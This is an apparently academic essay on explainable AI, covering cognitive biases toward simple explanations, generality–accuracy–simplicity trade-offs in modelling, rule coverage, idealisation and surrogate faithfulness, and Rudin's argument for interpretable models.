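In the fourth experiment, Lombrozo removed most of the bias by doing the multiplication for participants. Using the version with 50, 250 and 220 aliens, she told half of the 48 participants that about 73 aliens had both of the other diseases, and only 17% of them chose the single disease. The other half did not get this figure but had to choose the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. Changing the question helped less, as 46% still chose the single disease. In the second experiment, 69% of participants had solved a similar multiplication presented as a maths problem, so many of those who chose the less probable explanation could have worked out the right answer but apparently did not try.

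### What else affects the preference

In Lombrozo's experiments, the single-disease explanation had both fewer causes and fewer unexplained causes. Pacer and Lombrozo separated the two measures with new alien diseases, one of which could cause two others. Across four experiments, people's preferences followed the number of unexplained causes, not the total number. This is a problem for XAI methods that limit how many items an explanation may contain. If an explanation cites two units in a network that both respond to a third, adding the third makes the explanation longer but reduces the number of unexplained causes from two to one, and readers may well prefer the longer version.

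Simplicity is only one side of the comparison, because a complex explanation may account for the evidence better. By Bayes' theorem, the odds between two explanations H₁ and H₂, given data D, are:

P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)]

The first ratio on the right compares the explanations' *prior* probabilities, before anyone has seen the data. The second compares their *fit*, meaning how probable each explanation makes the data. *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation* (Johnson, Valenti and Keil, 2019) illustrates this with a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or the wings and the engine both did. If each failure happens independently with probability 1 in 1,000, and either explanation makes a crash certain, the single failure is 1,000 times as probable as the double one. But suppose that black smoke came from the engine before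 the crash. If smoke and a crash are certain given the double failure, but have a probability of 1 in 10,000 given the single one, the double failure becomes ten times as probable as the single one.

Johnson and colleagues found that people use the number of causes in an explanation to guess both its prior probability and its fit to the evidence. Some participants judged whether a randomly chosen elf was more likely to have one particular disease or two others. Others judged whether an elf with the single disease or an elf with the other two was more likely to develop a pair of symptoms. Neither group was given probabilities. On a scale from −5 (the single disease) to 5 (the two diseases), the average was −2.19 for the prior and 1.41 for the fit. Johnson and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people thought that more complex curves lay closer to a set of points than simpler curves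 that fit equally well. Readers of AI explanations could make a similar mistake and take a long list of features as a sign of faithfulness.

The result for fit depends on how the experimenter words the question. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) found that 233 people rated the single disease higher on both prior probability (33% against 23%) and fit (81% against 66%). In a supplementary study, they reproduced both this result and the opposite one, and traced the difference partly to what the wording implied about whether symptoms occur together.

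Vrantsidis and Lombrozo then gave another 233 people the priors and fits that the first group had estimated. Even after the researchers controlled for these numbers, people rated the single disease 13 points more probable and 24 points more satisfying on 100-point scales. Among people who estimated the numbers themselves, both gaps were about 28 points. Supplying the numbers halved the effect on judged probability but did not significantly reduce the effect on satisfaction. A user study that asks how satisfying an AI explanation is could favour short explanations for reasons unrelated to their truth.

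Efficiency may be one reason people prefer simple explanations. Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions* describes seven experiments by Claudia Sehl, Ori Friedman and Stephanie Denison with 2,820 people. Participants had similar preferences whether they were judging why an outcome happened or how to bring it about. In both cases they preferred simplicity when they had no statistics, but this preference often shrank or reversed when they learned how common or reliable the causes were.

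People also neglect the causes that an explanation rules out. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo used the example of a museum clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears cause the slowness, and a winding malfunction causes the skipping. If each fault affects 20% of clocks, the prior probability of misplaced spring-plugs alone is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 12.8%. The probability of the other two faults without misplaced spring-plugs is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 3.2%. If each fault affects 80% of clocks, these figures swap, because a clock with only one fault is now unusual. The participants' options listed the absent faults, yet on average people still considered the single fault more likely when faults were common. In a later experiment about factory machines, the bias disappeared when Vrantsidis and Lombrozo described the machines as in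 high-power or low-power mode instead of on or off. Each mode then had its own effects, which made it harder to ignore.

### When people prefer complexity

Zemla and colleagues took explanations of everyday questions from Reddit and found that people preferred the more complex ones. In a controlled follow-up, which the Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* summarises, people preferred an explanation with two causal mechanisms to one with either mechanism alone. If people were judging probability, this looks like a mistake, because two claims together can never be more probable than one of them alone. The Psychonomic Society's *Is simplicity always desirable in an explanation?* suggests that people have learned that such events usually have several causes. If readers take a single-cause explanation to mean that there were no other causes, they may be right to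 find it less probable than one with two causes.

Another possibility is that people were judging how much they had learned. In five later experiments, Zemla and colleagues (2023) found that describing the mechanisms behind causes weakened the preference for fewer causes. An explanation with more causes has room for more mechanisms, so it can be more complete. In *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be as complex as the event it explains. Any of these accounts might help explain why participants in Ahn and Alikhani's survey ranked complete explanations of AI decisions above contrastive ones. They also make it risky to apply results about alien diseases, which have few causes and unknown mechanisms, to every reader of an AI explanation.

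### The Bayesian argument for simplicity

A preference for simplicity could still be rational if simpler explanations are generally more likely to be true. *Bayesian Occam's Razor Is a Razor of the People* (Blanchard, Lombrozo and Nichols, 2018) describes an argument for this based on the flexibility of hypotheses. Suppose a coin comes up heads four times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, the probability of this result is 0.21. A more flexible hypothesis puts the chance of heads at n/10, where n is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. With n = 4, the result has a probability of 0.25, so the flexible hypothesis can fit better than the fair coin. But averaged over all eight values of n, the probability is only 0.11. If the two hypotheses were equally probable before the tosses, the fair coin is now almost twice as probable as the flexible hypothesis.

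The probabilities that a hypothesis gives to the possible results must add up to 1. The flexible hypothesis gives more probability than the fair coin to results such as one head or eight heads, so it has less left for results near the middle. The simpler hypothesis therefore does not always give the observed result a higher probability. If the coin had come up heads eight times, the flexible hypothesis would have given that result a probability of 0.09 and the fair coin only 0.04.

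Blanchard and colleagues found that people tend to judge a hypothesis less likely when it is more flexible, meaning that it allows more possible outcomes. Participants had to decide which of two species a family of frog-like animals belonged to, when the mother and both babies had two red spots. Young always inherit their mother's number of spots. Fewer participants chose the species called zorgits when zorgits could have one to four spots than when they always had two, and fewer still when they could have up to 100. Only 6% of participants mentioned flexibility when justifying their choice.

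This argument does not justify the preference in Lombrozo's experiments, because one disease and two diseases both predicted Treda's symptoms with certainty. Participants who knew the frequencies could calculate how much less probable two rare diseases were than one, so an extra preference for the single disease counts that difference twice. When nobody knows the frequencies, it is sensible to guess that one disease is more likely than two, provided the diseases are rare and having one does not make the other much more likely.

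The argument from flexibility also depends on the prior probabilities. Someone with good reason to expect n = 4 could assign most of the prior probability to that value, which would nearly eliminate the penalty for flexibility. Lombrozo adds that philosophers usually defend simplicity for theories that differ in the *kinds* of thing they assume to exist. Her participants were counting instances of diseases they already knew about, and it is unclear whether the same defence applies.

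### From diseases to trained models

Anyone with access to a trained model can rerun it with any input changed, whereas a doctor cannot rerun Treda's illness without Tritchet's syndrome. An engineer at the invented bank who wonders whether debt alone explains a refusal can enter the same applicant with an average debt and read the new score. Simplicity is most useful as a guide to truth when evidence is scarce, and here evidence is easy to get. If the coin had come up heads 400 times in 1,000 tosses, the flexible hypothesis would be about 70 million times as probable as the fair coin, given equal priors, which is enough to outweigh almost any initial preference for the simpler hypothesis.

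However, nobody can test a model on every input. Even an image of 100 pixels, each black or white, has about 10³⁰ possible versions, so a surrogate has to make predictions about inputs that nobody has tried. The argument from flexibility does apply to these predictions. An engineer who has tested 200 applicants could write a separate rule for each of them. This list would match the model on all 200, but the engineer could have written such a list for any other set of decisions, so the match is no evidence that the list will be right about the next applicant. A list of three rules that matched all 200 would be much more likely to be right, because three rules could have matched very few of the possible sets of decisions. How much more likely depends on how simple trained models tend to be. A large network may need hundreds of rules, and a preference learned from diseases or broken clocks is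 no guide to whether it does.

Often the engineer also knows that the simple explanation is not strictly true. The bank's rule list disagrees with its model about some applicants, so the probability that the list is the model's actual rule is zero, however short the list is. Simplicity then only makes the list easier to read, and the engineer can more usefully measure how often the list agrees with the model.

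Many inputs contribute to each output of a trained model, so causes there are also often common, like the faults in the clock experiment. "Your income was too low" is true of the refused applicant, but debt and years in the job also lowered the score relative to the average applicant. An applicant who ignores what the explanation leaves out may not think to ask about these other factors.

Most applicants cannot query the model, so they have to judge its explanations much as Lombrozo's participants judged diseases. Her third experiment suggests that someone who accepts "debt" as the reason for a refusal may come to overestimate how often debt leads to refusals. Her fourth suggests that the bank should state the relevant figures, such as how often a short rule list and a longer one each agree with its model. Participants mostly gave up the simpler explanation when given comparable figures,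 but they did not have to use their answers. An applicant who has to remember the rules and act on them might reasonably still choose the shorter list.

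## Generality against accuracy and simplicity

A rule can often become more accurate by applying to fewer people. The first line of the invented bank's rule list refuses everyone with an income below £35,000, and it is wrong about some applicants who have no debts. If it applied only to applicants who owe at least £10,000, it would be wrong only about some people with more than ten years in their job, but it would be less general because it would explain fewer refusals.

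In 1976 the psychologist Warren Thorngate argued that no theory of social behaviour can be general, accurate and simple at once. The organisation theorist Karl Weick illustrated this with a clock face, with "general" at twelve o'clock, "accurate" at four and "simple" at eight. A theory at two o'clock combines generality with accuracy and is as far as possible from simplicity. Weick advised researchers to pick a position, stop feeling guilty about the ideals they cannot reach from it, and keep in touch with researchers at other positions. This may be good advice, but the clock face is not evidence for Thorngate's claim, because Weick chose where to put the three words.

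Counting provides a better argument. Suppose a lender asks ten yes-or-no questions, so there are 1,024 kinds of applicant. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible models for deciding which kinds to approve, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less. Almost no model, therefore, has a short description that is right about every applicant. Allowing mistakes about a tenth of the kinds hardly helps, because each description would then fit at most 2⁴⁸⁰ models, and all the descriptions together would fit fewer than 2⁵⁸¹.

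However, Thorngate's claim does not hold for every AI system, since the bank's one-line formula is a general, accurate and simple explanation of the bank's model. The three criteria conflict only when the thing being explained has no short description that is accurate in every case. Counting cannot show whether a particular network has such a description, because training does not pick a model at random from all the possible ones.

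### Levins's three strategies

Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, made a similar claim about mathematical models of animal and plant populations. Genes, ages, other species and a changing environment all affect a population, and a biologist could try to include them all in perhaps 100 simultaneous equations. Levins argued that this would fail because there would be too many quantities to measure, computers could not solve the equations, and the solution would mean nothing to us even if they could. An engineer with a copy of a neural network already knows every parameter and can compute any output, so only the third problem remains.

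Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins held that a manageable model cannot maximise generality, realism and precision together. Many fishery biologists gave up generality, measuring the few quantities that governed one species in the short term to make exact predictions about it. Physicists who entered the field tended to give up realism, using predator-prey equations without time lags in the hope that the errors would cancel out. Levins and his colleague Robert MacArthur gave up precision. For example, they assumed only that a curve rises or falls, and predicted only that one kind of environment would favour more specialised species than another.

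Precision here means how definite a claim is, whether or not it is correct, so Levins's three criteria differ slightly from Thorngate's. In Levins's argument, simplicity is the requirement that the model be manageable.

General models also lose information by merging several quantities into one. In Levins's theory, changes over time, patchy habitats and low productivity all affect a species by making its environment uncertain. A biologist can predict the effects of that uncertainty but cannot tell from it which of these caused it. Similarly, a bank could explain all its loan refusals by "affordability", but an applicant could not tell from that whether to earn more or pay off a debt.

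Levins's remedy was to study one question with several models that simplify in different ways, and to trust the conclusions they share. In three quite different models, uncertain environments favoured species with broad niches. By contrast, the claim that fast-breeding species have smaller average populations held in two models, but adding outside predators to the simpler model could reverse the result.

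### The dispute over Levins's claim

In 1993 Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected that the three criteria do not have to conflict. They called a model more general if it applies to more real systems, and more realistic if it takes account of more of the independent variables that have an effect. They compared two equations for the growth of a population of size N:

dN/dt = rN

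dN/dt = rN + αN²

Here r is the growth rate and α is the effect of crowding. The second equation becomes the first when α is zero, so it covers every population that the first one covers, and others too. It also includes one more influence, and its predictions are just as exact once the numbers are filled in.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, admitted that he had offered no argument for the trade-off in 1966 because it had seemed too obvious to need one. He had claimed only that the criteria cannot all be maximized at once, and he thought it absurd to deny that they can sometimes increase together. He drew the available models as points on a graph with one criterion on each axis. Scientists can improve a poor model on both criteria until it reaches the boundary, called the Pareto front, where the trade-off becomes unavoidable. There is no trade-off if the set of models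 is rectangular, because the model at the top right corner is best on both criteria. Levins said that anyone who believed biology was like this would have to prove it.

This doesn't rule out that the set is a rectangle. Levins argued in general that a maximum under constraints is usually lower than one without them, which is true but doesn't specify the constraints. For explanations of the bank's model, the one-line formula is the set's best corner.

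Levins was more convincing about what modellers do in practice. He pointed out that if extra terms always improved a model on all three criteria, nobody would stop adding them. Mathematically, a crowding effect of zero is just another value of α, but a biologist who adds crowding to a model has to look for it, measure it and decide whether it exists. Some additions make a model less realistic. "Plants need nutrients" is true and general, but a model that names only zinc and magnesium misleads people about nitrogen by omitting it. A feature attribution that names two inputs out of forty may mislead its reader in the same way.

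Odenbaugh (2002), in *Complex Systems, Trade-Offs and Theoretical Population Biology*, defends Levins along these lines. In his view, the thesis concerns the practice of building models as well as their formal properties, so Orzack and Sober's cases do not refute it. Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, also replies to Orzack and Sober and extends Levins's view to evolutionary genetics. This reading makes the thesis easier to defend but weaker. If the trade-off comes from the limits of scientists and their tools, it should ease as the tools improve. For explanations of AI systems, the limit least likely to ease is how much a human reader can take in.

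### What can be proved

Matthewson and Weisberg (2009), in *The Structure of Tradeoffs in Model Building*, distinguish three things people mean when they say that two criteria trade off. In a *strict* trade-off, raising either criterion always lowers the other. In an *increase* trade-off, the two cannot rise together, but one can rise while the other stays the same. In a *Levins* trade-off, the two cannot both be at their maximum. Levins defends only this last claim in his reply to Orzack and Sober.

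They also distinguish the number of actual targets a model applies to from the number of possible ones. *What are General Models About* explains that ecologists value the logistic growth equation largely because it applies to many actual populations. Thomas Schelling's model of residential segregation is valuable because it can teach people how segregation could arise, even if no actual city fits it closely.

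The distinction between possible and actual targets affects what can be proved about precision. Take the statement "the score is twice the income minus some multiple of the debt", which is true of many possible lending models. Replacing "some multiple" with "three times" makes the statement more precise. It also rules out some of those models and adds none, so the number of possible targets must fall. Precision and possible generality therefore have a strict trade-off. The number of actual targets might not fall, since every lender that uses such a formula may happen to multiply debt by three. But it cannot rise, so precision and actual generality have an increase trade-off.

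These proofs compare a statement with a narrower version of itself, so a precise formula could still cover more cases than an unrelated vague one. They also don't prove Thorngate's claim, because they concern precision, and a vague statement can be perfectly accurate.

For a single AI model, the targets can be inputs instead of lenders. A rule might be right about all of last year's applicants but wrong about a kind of person who has never applied. An auditor reviewing last year's decisions needs the rule to cover only the actual applicants, while a bank about to open branches in another country needs it to cover possible applicants too.

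Alirio Rosales and Adam Morton claim more broadly that strengthening one explanatory virtue will usually weaken another. They reject the idea that every shortcoming of an explanation can be fixed. The great equations of theoretical physics unify many phenomena but leave out causal detail, while some experiments reveal the causal detail of one case but little about others. They rely on examples from physics and biology, which can support "usually" only if the examples are typical.

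Rice (2025) argues in *The Experiment-Applicability Tradeoff in Scientific Model Building* that philosophers have focused too much on how models represent the world and neglected practical limits such as scarce data. He describes a trade-off between building a model that scientists can test against the data they have and one that applies in many contexts. He regards this trade-off as a tendency rather than a strict limit, and uses three case studies to show that the best balance depends on the context.

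### Generality as connection

An explanation can also be general because it connects facts that would otherwise seem unrelated. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, call this *co-explanation*. For an explanation E and facts x₁ to xₙ, they define it as:

co-explanation = log [ P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E)) ]

The fraction is the probability that E gives to all the facts jointly, divided by the product of the probabilities that E gives to each fact alone.

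Suppose a lender has refused ten applicants from one district. One explanation is that it decides every application by tossing a coin. Another is that it has blacklisted half of all districts and refuses everyone who lives in them. Under either explanation, each refusal on its own has a probability of 1/2, so the denominator is 1/1,024. The probability of all ten refusals together is also 1/1,024 under the coin explanation, but 1/2 under the blacklist explanation. With logarithms to base 2, the coin explanation therefore has a co-explanation of 0 and the blacklist explanation has 9. Each further refusal from the same district would add 1 to the blacklist explanation's figure.

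Wojtowicz and DeDeo use *descriptiveness* for how well an explanation predicts each fact separately, measured as the sum of the logarithms of the facts' probabilities. The coin and the blacklist both have a descriptiveness of −10. Descriptiveness plus co-explanation equals the logarithm of the joint probability, which is −10 for the coin and −1 for the blacklist.

An explanation can cover every case and still have no co-explanation. The explanation that the lender refuses everyone would cover every applicant and make all ten refusals certain, but its co-explanation would be 0, because learning of one refusal would tell you nothing new about the next. Co-explanation also depends on how people divide up the facts. Wojtowicz and DeDeo imagine a disease in which high temperature goes with low blood oxygen. If doctors recorded temperature minus oxygen as a single quantity, the same explanation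 would become less co-explanatory and more descriptive, but the sum of the two values would not change.

Whether generality conflicts with precision depends on which kind of generality is meant. Wojtowicz and DeDeo define an explanation's *unification* as the co-explanation that someone should expect if the explanation is true, and they treat unification as one of the two components of precision. An explanation that is general in the sense of connecting more facts is therefore more precise, other things being equal. But Matthewson and Weisberg show that a statement that is general in the sense of allowing more possible cases is less precise.

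People do not always prefer the more unifying explanation. Wojtowicz and DeDeo describe an experiment by Sangeet Khemlani and colleagues that asked why Lois painted her nails in the shower. One answer was that she feared spilling polish on an antique rug, and another was that she was obsessive-compulsive. The second connects this behaviour to many others, yet participants tended to prefer explanations like the first. This is compatible with people favouring pregnancy as the explanation for Cheryl's three symptoms, because Cheryl had all three, whereas nobody had observed Lois doing the other things that the second answer predicts.

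The opposite mistake is to overvalue co-explanation relative to descriptiveness. According to Wojtowicz and DeDeo, this can lead people to force every example under one explanation instead of allowing exceptions. An auditor who liked the blacklist explanation might dismiss an approval from the district as a clerical error, even though a single genuine approval would refute the blacklist.

### Coverage and correctness of rules

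XAI researchers often measure the generality of a rule by its *coverage*, the share of cases to which it applies. The rule's *correctness* is the share of those cases in which the model does what the rule predicts. Suppose a second lender has used its model on 10,000 applications. The broad rule "people who owe more than £15,000 are refused" covers 30% of them and is correct for 90% of those. Adding the condition "and have been in their job for less than two years" cuts coverage to 12% and raises correctness to 99%. Suppose engineers could find two more rules like this narrow one, each covering a different 12% of applications.

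| | Broad rule | Narrow rule | Three narrow rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants covered | 3,000 | 1,200 | 3,600 |
| Rule is right | 2,700 | 1,188 | 3,564 |
| Rule is wrong | 300 | 12 | 36 |
| Applicants not covered | 7,000 | 8,800 | 6,400 |

Adding the condition to the broad rule removes 288 mistakes, but also 1,512 correct explanations, or 5.25 for every mistake. The narrow rule is better only if a wrong explanation does more harm than 5.25 correct ones do good. That could be true for people who would give up a secure job or sell a car because of what they were told. It is less likely for a manager who wants a rough idea of what the model does.

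Together, the three narrow rules cover more applicants than the broad rule and are correct more often, but they are three rules instead of one and have more than three times as many conditions. This is the conflict that Thorngate described. Whether it arises depends on the model, though. The engineers might instead find a single condition that separates the 300 mistakes from the rest, and adding it to the broad rule would give one slightly longer rule that covers 27% of applicants without error.

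Correctness also means little without the model's overall refusal rate. If this lender refused 89% of all applicants, a rule that was right about 90% of those with large debts would show almost nothing about the effect of debt. The rule "everyone is refused" would be 89% correct and cover every applicant.

*Anchors*, a well-known method from 2018, handles the trade-off by setting a minimum for correctness, such as 95%, and searching for the rule with the widest coverage that meets it. At that minimum, it would reject the broad rule and accept the narrow one. The minimum determines how much coverage to give up, so someone still has to decide how bad a wrong explanation would be.

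### Local, regional and global explanations

Local explanations have the smallest coverage, since each covers a single output, and global explanations have the largest. *Regional* explanations fall between them, covering one group of inputs, such as all applicants under 25. A doctor who uses a diagnostic model might want one explanation for patients who smoke and another for patients who exercise.

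The accuracy or simplicity lost in moving from a local explanation to a global one depends on the model. The first bank's formula applies the same three weights to everybody, so the global explanation and an applicant's own figures are enough to explain that applicant's score. Suppose the bank changed its model to ignore years in the job for applicants under 25. Two formulas, one for each age group, would then explain every score exactly, while any single formula with fixed weights would be simpler but wrong about many people. A large neural network may treat far more groups differently.

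Some methods build global explanations out of local ones. Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan (2022) divide the inputs of interest into regions, each with one explanation that holds throughout it, and present the regions as a map. They produced maps for four kinds of model on medical data about heart disease and diabetes. *ExplainReduce* (2025) starts from a large set of simple models, each of which imitates the original near one input, and reduces them to a small set that can stand in for the rest. Keeping more regions or simple models should make the global explanation more accurate, but gives the reader more to study.

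A local explanation often omits the range of cases it covers. An applicant told "You were refused because you owe £16,000" cannot tell whether the model would refuse a friend with the same debt. In 2024 Maruf and colleagues compared explanations that include this range, such as the statement that the model accepts 70 of the 80 cars with four doors and a large boot, with explanations designed to make the output less surprising, for instance by explaining why a feature that looks important did not decide the outcome. Zukerman reports that people liked the two kinds about equally and rated them similarly for completeness, helpfulness in understanding the AI, freedom from unnecessary information, and encouragement to act on the prediction. At the time, Zukerman knew of only one other study of explanations that state their coverage, by Buçinca and colleagues in 2021.

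The ratings suggest that readers do not mind the extra sentence, but not that it helps them. From "70 of 80", readers can work out that the rule is right 87.5% of the time, but not what share of all cars the 80 are or how often the model accepts cars overall. A more direct test would be to ask readers to predict the model's output for other cars, including some with two doors, and count how often they apply the explanation to cars it does not cover.

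## Truth against ease of understanding

The broad rule about debt in the previous section was wrong about 300 applicants, and the lender might have accepted those mistakes because the rule covered so many people. Scientists also accept false statements because the truth would be too complicated to take in. A physics student who works out how fast a block slides down a slope usually starts by assuming no friction. At 30 degrees, this gives an acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared. On an icy slope with a coefficient of friction of 0.02, the correct figure is about 4.7, so the assumption causes only a small error. The answer is useless on a rubbery surface with a coefficient of 0.6, where a block placed at rest does not slide at all.

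### Idealisation in science

Philosophers call a deliberate falsehood of this kind an *idealisation*. Nancy Cartwright argued in *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983) that the basic laws of physics explain so much because they describe simplified situations, and that they are false descriptions of how real objects behave. Newton's law of gravitation, for example, gives the wrong total force between two bodies that carry an electric charge. Catherine Elgin calls a falsehood "true enough" when its inaccuracy does not matter for the purpose at hand.

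Angela Potochnik allows larger departures from the truth. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which bats that share food are later fed in return. The model treats the bats as an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Population size and sexual reproduction affect how a trait spreads, but Potochnik thinks biologists have to leave them out to see the effect of reciprocity.

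*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) contrasts a successful idealisation with a failed one. The ideal gas law assumes that gas particles do not interact. Physicists can correct it by adding terms for the interactions, but these terms become vanishingly small at low pressure and high temperature, so the false assumption correctly indicates that interactions hardly matter there. The failed idealisation was in a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the modellers later removed the limit.

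Philosophers disagree about whether falsehoods themselves provide understanding. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), some hold that only true explanations do, others allow some parts of an explanation to be false, and others accept distorted accounts. The gas law seems to fit the intermediate view. A physicist learns something roughly true from it about pressure and volume. The assumption that gas particles never interact is a convenient way to learn this, but anyone who believed it would be mistaken.

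### Surrogates as idealisations

In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher used this work to defend explainable AI. His main example was LIME, the method behind the experiment with wolves and huskies. LIME makes many small changes to an input, records the model's outputs, and fits a weighted sum of features to them, giving most influence to the inputs closest to the original. A neural network does not compute its answer this way, just as gases do not behave exactly as the gas law describes. Fleisher argued that LIME's surrogates have the same benefits as scientific idealisations. They are simple, mark some features as unimportant by giving them no weight, and focus on small changes, which an applicant may be able to make. He concluded only that an unfaithful surrogate *can* give real understanding, and left open how often current methods do.

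The invented bank's rule list correctly predicts that the bank will refuse the applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. But it wrongly implies that an income of £35,000 would lead to approval and that paying off the debt would change nothing. The model's score would be only 60 with the higher income, but would reach the required 80 without the debt. The list is good enough for predicting this decision, but it would mislead the applicant about how to get approved.

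*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) builds this dependence into its definition of an explanation as a surrogate that answers a chosen set of causal questions about a system, such as what the model would decide if the debt were zero. The surrogate's error is the gap between its answers and the system's. On this definition, nobody can say how accurate the bank's list is until someone chooses the questions.

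Sullivan adds further conditions from Michael Strevens's theory of idealisation, under which an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. One possible test is to remove the features that an explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the model's decision stays the same. If removing a feature means setting it to its average, "You were refused because of your income" passes, because the applicant would still be refused, with a score of 66, if their debt and years in the job were average. The bat model would fail a test like this, so Strevens's rule is stricter than Potochnik's view. The stricter rule seems right for loan applicants, because an omitted influence may be the one they could most easily change.

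The reader also has to know that the explanation is an idealisation. Physicists generally know when the gas law stops working, but most people given an explanation of an AI decision have no comparable training. Sullivan judged that LIME and SHAP (a popular method based on Shapley values) both risked failing her conditions. She cited a test in which even the best method agreed with the model only about 85% of the time, and an attack that hid the most important feature from both methods' explanations. She knew of no experiment that had applied the removal test.

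*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) defends a weaker claim than Fleisher's. A surrogate can help people grasp how a model's inputs and outputs are connected, even if only probabilistically. This gives them a kind of understanding, but it does not explain why the model behaves as it does.

### Rudin's case against surrogates

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong". If an explanation were completely faithful, it would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. A simpler surrogate must therefore be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten, and people who receive an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is wrong. She therefore wants developers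 to avoid surrogates in high-stakes decisions.

Even a surrogate that matches every output may be unfaithful. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race to imitate a model that doesn't use it. She suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

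Rudin's argument is strong against surrogates that stand in for a whole model, but it does not apply to every simple explanation, because an explanation can be true without being complete. "You would have been approved with an income of £45,000" is true of the invented bank's model, although it leaves out nearly everything else about it. Crook and colleagues add that an incomplete explanation can be enough to expose a fault, and that a complete one may hide the fault among details. If a model contains redundant parts, a surrogate can also be simpler than the model and exactly equivalent to it. Rudin would presumably say that the developer should then use the surrogate instead of the model.

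Simple models also have a practical advantage, since fewer inputs leave less room for typing errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain an error. With exactly 130 independent entries, the figure would be 73%.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are on the same task. The weaker rule has the advantage of producing evidence about how much accuracy, if any, would be lost by using an interpretable model.

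### How accurate simple models are

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. On data from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. But COMPAS is a poor example of a complicated model, because experts designed it by hand and Rudin believes it would be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore better evidence against secrecy than against complexity, although she also reports that standard machine-learning methods do about as well as interpretable ones at this task.

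When her team predicted failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms they tried differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and fixing them, which is easier with a model that people can read.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers that compared the two kinds of model on 430 datasets. An additive model adds up one curve per feature, so a person can plot each curve to see how that feature affects the prediction. The bank's formula is an additive model whose curves are straight lines. The papers' conclusions favoured neural networks on 27% of the datasets and additive models on 19%, with no clear verdict on 46%. Doohan and colleagues also compared the reported performance figures and found neither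 kind of model consistently better. Networks tended to do better with more data and more features, though this advantage had narrowed over time.

The median dataset in the review had only 1,400 observations and seven features, and 70% of the networks whose depth was reported had just one hidden layer. The review is therefore good evidence that a lender with a small table of data should try an additive model, but weak evidence about large networks trained on rich data.

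*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) is a newer benchmark with stronger opaque models. It compares six methods on 40 datasets, 16 of them synthetic. Explainable boosting machines, which are additive models that can also include pairs of features, had the best average rank, at 2.75. LightGBM and XGBoost, which each combine many decision trees into one opaque model, averaged 2.80 and 3.20. On the real datasets alone, LightGBM was narrowly ahead. Two interpretable models that were more compact trailed the leaders by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC, the percentage of pairs of one positive and one negative case that a model ranks correctly. Using an additive model barely reduced performance here, while making the model shorter reduced it by a small but measurable amount. Billa and colleagues also found explainable boosting machines among the best interpretable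 methods for predicting quantities, along with a method that searches for formulas.

The case for simple models is much weaker outside tabular data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that combinations of decision trees generally beat deep networks on such data, but that each branch of a tree uses only one feature. This limits trees on very large datasets with poorly defined features. Crook and colleagues make a similar argument about "hidden patterns", combinations of inputs too complicated for anyone to write down as features. A single pixel is almost no help in telling whether a picture shows a wolf. No rule list or additive model can do the work of a large language model, so Rudin's advice doesn't help someone who needs an explanation of a chatbot's answer.

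### Soundness and completeness

Designers can simplify an explanation by saying things that are not quite true or by leaving things out. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, compared these options in an experiment with a song recommender. They defined *soundness* as how truthful each part of an explanation is, and *completeness* as how much of the system the explanation describes.

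Kulesza and colleagues gave 17 people, none with a background in computer science, up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. The recommender searched the records of 200,000 listeners for the 15 whose tastes were closest to the participant's, and used their favourite artists to find candidate songs. It then chose among the songs with 100 decision trees, which voted using features such as tempo and loudness. The less sound explanations described a simpler model that imitated the 100 trees.

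| Soundness / completeness | Explanation of the song choice | Similar listeners shown | Confidence shown | Overview of the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High / high | sample of the actual trees | 15 | yes | yes |
| Medium / medium | one imitation tree | 10 | yes | no |
| High / low | sample of the actual trees | 5 | no | no |
| Low / high | one imitation tree with a single feature | 15 | yes | yes |

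After each song, a researcher asked participants why they thought the system had recommended it. Participants also answered questions at the end. The researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

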